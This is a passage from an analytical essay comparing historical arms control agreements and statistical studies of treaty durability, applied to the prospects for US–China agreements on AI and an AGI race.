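These results suggest that a failed pause could be dangerous. Each government would have learned from registers and inspections how close the other was. If the two governments were nearly equal and a small lead seemed decisive, they would begin the race in the conditions that Emery-Xu and colleagues find most dangerous.

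*The IAEA Solution* models a different agreement, in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such an agreement can sometimes be self-enforcing. In Gan's model, though, sharing anything that speeds up capability research would shorten the leader's response window. Safety research would be better to share because it does not help the follower catch up.

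*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether a government would gain by cheating. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches the most competent people at every mental task. The paper argues that the first country to build it might not be able to dominate the others, because rivals could steal the model or sabotage the project. A race would also make humans more likely to lose control of AI.

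| | Both hold back (R) | Race alone (T) | Both race (P) | Hold back alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing, as they describe it | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Their own view | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

In the first row, a government does better by racing whatever its rival does. In the second, it does better by holding back if its rival also holds back, so trust matters again. With these numbers the trust threshold is one third, but this figure is an illustration because Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum intend only the order of the payoffs to count.

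The main disagreement with Gan is over whether T exceeds R. The doubts about domination only lower T from 4 to 3, the original value of R. R exceeds T only after R is raised to 5 to account for the benefits of cooperation and deterrence. Some of those benefits depend on verification and enforcement, which are treated as feasible but whose cost is not estimated. Gan's model shows that this cost could be high enough to prevent an agreement.

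Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also consider deterrence by the threat of sabotage. They expect this to work only temporarily, because better algorithms and chips will eventually let developers advance without large data centres that a rival can target. A false alarm would be much more dangerous than in Gan's model, where the response is to restart research. A government that wrongly believed its rival was secretly training a powerful model might fire missiles at the data centre, and the attack could escalate to nuclear war.

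## How the cases compare and what the statistics show

The table compares the six historical agreements with the channels between the United States and China.

| Agreement or channel | Beliefs | Power | Was verification working? | Who left | Restraint that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naval treaties, 1922–36 | Japan had long distrusted Western aims | The American fleet was about to grow | Yes, through ordinary intelligence | Japan | The US, Britain and France still limited the size of ships and guns |
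| SALT II, 1979–86 | American trust collapsed in 1979 and was starting to recover by 1986 | No sudden change | Yes, by national technical means | The US | Both sides largely kept the unratified limits until 1986 |
| ABM Treaty, 1972–2002 | US–Russian relations were fairly good | Russia had weakened, and other states were building missiles | Yes, by national technical means | The US | A 2002 treaty cut warheads without verification |
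| Iraq inspections, 1991–98 | American distrust grew although Iraq had disarmed | Inspections made the regime easier to overthrow | Partly, since Iraq obstructed some visits | Iraq | Iraq did not rebuild nuclear, chemical or biological weapons |
| INF Treaty, 1987–2019 | The US accused Russia of cheating from 2014 | China built missiles that the treaty denied to its parties | Inspections ended in 2001, but US intelligence found the Russian missile | The US, after a Russian violation | None agreed |
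| New START, 2011–26 | Relations collapsed after 2022 | China's arsenal grew | Inspections stopped in 2020 and data exchanges in 2023 | Russia suspended its part, and the treaty later expired | Both sides roughly kept the limits until expiry |
| US–China hacking pledge, 2015 | Washington expected cheating from the start | No sudden change | No agreed system | Neither side formally | Detected hacking fell for a time |
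| US–China military and nuclear talks, 2022–24 | Unclear | No sudden change | Nothing to verify | China | Most talks resumed, but the nuclear talks had not by January 2025 |
| US–China AI talks, 2024–26 | Low trust throughout | The US led, by margins that varied with the measure | Nothing to verify | Nobody, though the 2024 format lapsed | Statements on human control |

Poor verification did not end most of these agreements. Monitoring still worked when Japan left the naval treaties and when the United States abandoned the SALT II limits and the ABM Treaty. It also exposed the Russian missile in the INF case, and New START's limits lasted longer than its inspections. Verification still matters, because states seldom sign agreements they cannot monitor, so the agreements that exist are mostly ones where monitoring looked feasible from the start.

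Distrust did more to block new terms than to end existing limits, which held through some very hostile years. Distrust made Russia unwilling to amend the ABM Treaty, and it probably contributed to Washington's silence when Russia offered to extend New START's limits in 2025.

Relative power had changed, or was about to, in every historical case except SALT II. This is weaker support for the power explanation than it may seem, because almost any agreement that lasts for decades will see such a change. If four in five agreements see one whether or not they end, the chance of finding one in at least five of six cases is about two in three.

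Japan's case roughly fits Powell's model, in which the declining state leaves, but the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty does not. In the ABM, INF and New START cases, much of the change in power came from countries outside each treaty. Opponents of the limits had also recently gained control of policy when Japan gave notice and when the United States left the ABM and INF treaties.

The US–China channels are little help in judging the effect of power, since none of them limited what either country could build.

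### What makes states sign

Statistical studies cover many more agreements, but most examine why states sign them rather than why they end. The causes can differ. For example, a government may sign because it needs to save money, and the agreement may then last because each side fears retaliation.

Vaynman's count of about 225 agreements includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. In her 2014 doctoral dissertation, she used agreements from 1816 to 2007 to test her theory that political upheaval makes arms control more likely. She measured upheaval by changes of cabinet or chief executive and by demonstrations, riots or strikes. She used a logit model, which estimates how each factor changes the odds that a pair of states will sign an agreement.

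Both kinds of upheaval raised the odds even when she controlled for other influences on arms control. Their effect on the amount of monitoring in an agreement depended on the two states' earlier relationship, as her theory of hedging and risking predicts.

Even a large effect would leave most upheavals without an agreement. If a pair of rivals normally has a 2 percent chance of signing in a given year and an upheaval doubles the odds, the chance rises to only 3.9 percent. The data also combine agreements that may have different causes, since a defeated state may sign regardless of what it thinks of the winner's intentions. And a treaty among 20 states creates 190 pairs, so a few large treaties can dominate a test on pairs unless the model corrects for this.

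Rose Gottemoeller, the New START negotiator, concludes from Vaynman's book that governments should look for chances to negotiate in times of rapid change and mistrust. Her advice is about signing agreements, but the same upheaval might also bring to power a faction that wants to leave an older one.

In *Adversarial conventional arms control in Europe*, Lippert (2025) examines the terms states accepted in 29 European agreements on conventional forces since 1918 and asks when the stronger side gives up some of its lead. He expected this to depend on whether the stronger side sees the region as peaceful, thinks the military balance is unstable, and lacks the resources to stay ahead. He scored each agreement on these conditions and compared the predicted terms with the actual ones.

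| | Stronger side lost relative power | Terms kept the status quo |
|---|---|---|
| Theory predicted a loss | 4 | 3 |
| Theory predicted no loss | 3 | 19 |

The theory was right in 23 of 29 cases, but predicting that the stronger side would never give ground would have been right in 22. The theory does better at identifying the cases where the stronger side did give ground. This happened in four of the seven cases where the theory predicted it, and in only three of the other 22. With so few such cases, scoring one or two agreements differently could change the result noticeably.

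The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 was one of the misses. Lippert suggests that in such cases the stronger side could tolerate the loss because the agreement did not affect its other military strengths.

His most useful finding for the question of survival is that agreements rarely change the existing balance. If 22 of 29 only recorded the balance or front line of the day, later growth on either side would make many of them out of date. This supports the power explanation indirectly, but does not show how often states leave when the terms no longer fit.

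### What makes agreements last

Nelson (2013), in *Improving the Efficacy of Arms Control*, studies both whether agreements are signed and whether they last. She combined case studies with data on about 43 negotiations between 1945 and 2010, including failures. She found that modest goals make agreement quicker and easier, but that the resulting agreements tend not to last. The durable agreements contained a wide range of terms, including confidence-building measures such as exchanges of military data. This finding about durability conflicts with the advice negotiators often hear, which is to keep agreements narrow and short to reduce risk.

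Nelson explains this by distinguishing risk from uncertainty. A narrow agreement can protect the parties from dangers they foresee, while a broader one gives them more ways to cope with what they don't. Her main example of durability is the Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty of 1990, which limited tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons. She credits its intrusive confidence-building measures with keeping it useful after the Cold War. But in 2013 she already had to account for withdrawals from the treaty, and Russia formally left in 2023.

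The agreements in the table don't clearly support Nelson's finding. The ABM Treaty had no inspections and lasted 30 years, while the INF Treaty had very intrusive ones for its first 13 years and lasted just over 31. The London naval treaty covered every main class of warship but expired on the same day as the narrower Washington treaty, which was eight years older. Good relations might also explain her result, because governments that get on well can agree on more and have less reason to leave a treaty.

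Nelson notes that there is little evidence on how effective arms control is in general. Researchers have studied the survival of military alliances more closely. Leeds and Savun, in *Terminating Alliances*, ask why states abrogate their alliances, and *Premature Alliance Termination* also covers decisions to renegotiate them. *Testing alternative models of alliance duration, 1816-1984* follows 207 alliances with a hazard model, which estimates the chance that an alliance will end at a given time if it has lasted until then. The paper tests several explanations together, including outside threats, changes in national capabilities and domestic politics, so that the effect of one is not attributed to another.

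A similar study of arms control could help separate belief shifts from power shifts. It would need regular measures of what each government thought of the other, which are much harder to obtain than figures on military spending.

*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* examines bilateral alliances between 1919 and 2001. When support for a non-democracy's government shifted to different social groups, the state became more likely to break an alliance before its scheduled end. Similar changes in democracies had no effect. The American exits from the ABM and INF treaties do not fit this pattern, since both followed a change of administration. Arms control may be more partisan in the United States than its alliances are. Alliances are also an imperfect guide to arms control, because a state that breaks an alliance loses a partner's help, while a state that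 leaves an arms agreement invites a rival to build more weapons.

In *The Post-Power Shift Effectiveness of International Security Institutions*, Choi (2021) uses three case histories to examine which security arrangements keep working after relative power changes. Choi argues that they do best when they include only one great power and mainly restrict smaller states. NATO has one great power, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly stops smaller states from acquiring nuclear weapons. The Concert of Europe, through which the great powers managed disputes after 1815, included all of them and restricted them too, and it broke down with the Crimean War.

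By this reasoning, limits on both the United States and China would be especially vulnerable to a power shift, although Choi thinks great powers can adjust to small shifts. The evidence is thin. The Concert is the failure among the three cases, yet it lasted longer than any agreement in the table. Choi also sets a low bar for success, counting an arrangement as effective if its members cooperate in good faith, even if they do not solve the problem.

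### Keeping arms control apart from other disputes

Specialists often explain the rise and decline of US–Russian arms control by three conditions, none of which corresponds exactly to beliefs or power. Both governments had to be willing to keep their other disputes, including accusations of cheating, from disrupting arms control. Both American parties had to support it. And the two governments had to deal jointly with new missile technology, whether they developed it themselves or it spread to other countries.

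Between 1972 and 2001, negotiations succeeded when all three conditions held. American bombing in Vietnam complicated the end of the first SALT talks but did not stop them. The United States and the Soviet Union resumed talks in 1985 despite their dispute over the Krasnoyarsk radar, and their 1991 strategic arms treaty survived the Soviet collapse.

After 2001, the United States and Russia protected fewer of their arms control agreements. The United States gave up limits on missile defence, and by 2019 neither side was protecting the INF Treaty. They still protected the limits on long-range offensive weapons, so New START inspections continued after Russia annexed Crimea.

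Support in Washington also narrowed. New START took ten months to ratify, even though senior American military leaders testified in its favour. No Republican administration since 1991 has negotiated a verifiable nuclear agreement with Moscow and brought it into force. American officials would not offer Russia a legally binding limit on missile defence because they knew the Senate would reject it.

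Missile technology connected these problems. North Korean and Iranian missiles contributed to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, and in 2018 Putin presented a series of new weapons as a response to that withdrawal. The American and Russian governments' views of each other therefore don't fully explain how this sequence began.

This explanation improves on issue linkage alone because it addresses why governments sometimes keep their disputes separate. However, it is hard to observe a government's willingness to shield talks without looking at whether the talks survived, so the argument can become circular. That willingness may also depend on power, since the United States stopped protecting the ABM Treaty when Russia could do little in response. The domestic part of the explanation covers only American politics.

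Beijing let the Shenzhen summit go ahead despite new American chip rules, although it did not protect its talks with Washington from other disputes in 2022 or 2024.

### Does arms control fail when states need it?

The strategist Colin Gray argued in a 1992 book that arms control must fail between politically hostile states. Keith Payne restates the argument in his foreword to *Enduring Arms Control Myths* (Dodge, 2026). Trachtenberg, a former American defence official, applies it to Russia and China in *Why Arms Control Must Fail* (2025) and quotes Gray's remark that arms control works best when needed least.

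In this argument, weapons are a symptom of political conflict. The United States needs no arms treaty with Britain because neither fears the other. It might need one with Russia or China, but Trachtenberg thinks both want to overturn the international order that the United States wants to preserve. They will therefore refuse to give up weapons that serve their aim, and will use agreements to hold back American programmes. Dodge adds that authoritarian governments break limits that become inconvenient while the United States keeps to them, and that negotiations do not in themselves improve political relations. She recommends a permanent team to challenge American negotiators' assumptions.

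The nuclear agreements of 1987 and 1991 support part of this, because relations improved before the two sides signed them. The unilateral pledges that George H. W. Bush, Gorbachev and Yeltsin made in 1991 and 1992 support it too. The pledges involved no treaty or verification, a risk neither side would have taken ten years earlier, and by one estimate they took 17,000 short-range nuclear weapons out of service.

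But the United States badly wanted those Soviet weapons withdrawn. A failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991 had raised the fear that Moscow would lose control of them. The need for arms control was high even though hostility was low, a combination that Gray's saying does not account for.

The SALT II limits and New START count more directly against Gray's claim. Reagan kept to SALT II during some of the worst years of the Cold War, and Russia seems to have stayed close to New START's limits while fighting a war in which the United States armed its opponent. Hostile states can evidently restrain themselves, though by then the limits required few further cuts in either case. Gray's claim is more convincing if it means that hostile states will not make large sacrifices for an agreement.

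Trachtenberg's main historical example is the growth of the Soviet arsenal after 1972, which American officials had expected the ABM Treaty to discourage. But the accompanying agreement froze missile launchers, not warheads, so the Soviet Union could add warheads without violating it. The example shows the effect of loose terms at least as clearly as the effect of hostility.

Dodge points out that the United States and Russia reduced their warheads after the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty, although critics had predicted an arms race. Russia was too weak to start one at the time, and Putin's new weapons came later. She also contrasts American compliance with foreign cheating without mentioning that the United States left the ABM Treaty for reasons other than a Russian violation.

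Gray's claim is hard to disprove, because a defender can always reply that rivals who kept an agreement were not really hostile or that the agreement did not matter. Even if the claim is right, it does not count against the current US–China dialogue on AI. Trachtenberg favours regular communication with Moscow and Beijing, and objects only to turning it into negotiations that he expects to fail.

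### The limits of the evidence

Six historical agreements are too few to separate the possible causes. If beliefs, power, verification, domestic politics and issue linkage were each either present or absent, there would be 32 combinations, and the table can contain at most six. Several causes also changed together, as when Russia's missile and China's build-up both weakened the INF Treaty.

The choice of cases could distort the result too. The historical agreements in the table are well known partly because they ended. The table omits the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has lasted since 1968 through enormous changes in relative power. If many less famous agreements have survived similar changes, the table exaggerates the danger of power shifts. It also leaves out agreements that rivals never signed because they distrusted each other, so it may understate the importance of beliefs.

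The evidence about beliefs comes mainly from what leaders said. Trachtenberg, for example, relies on Putin's public talk of an "irreconcilable struggle" over the world order, which may have been meant partly for Russian voters. Private records are scarce and uneven, but historians can count battleships, so power shifts may look more important simply because they are better documented.
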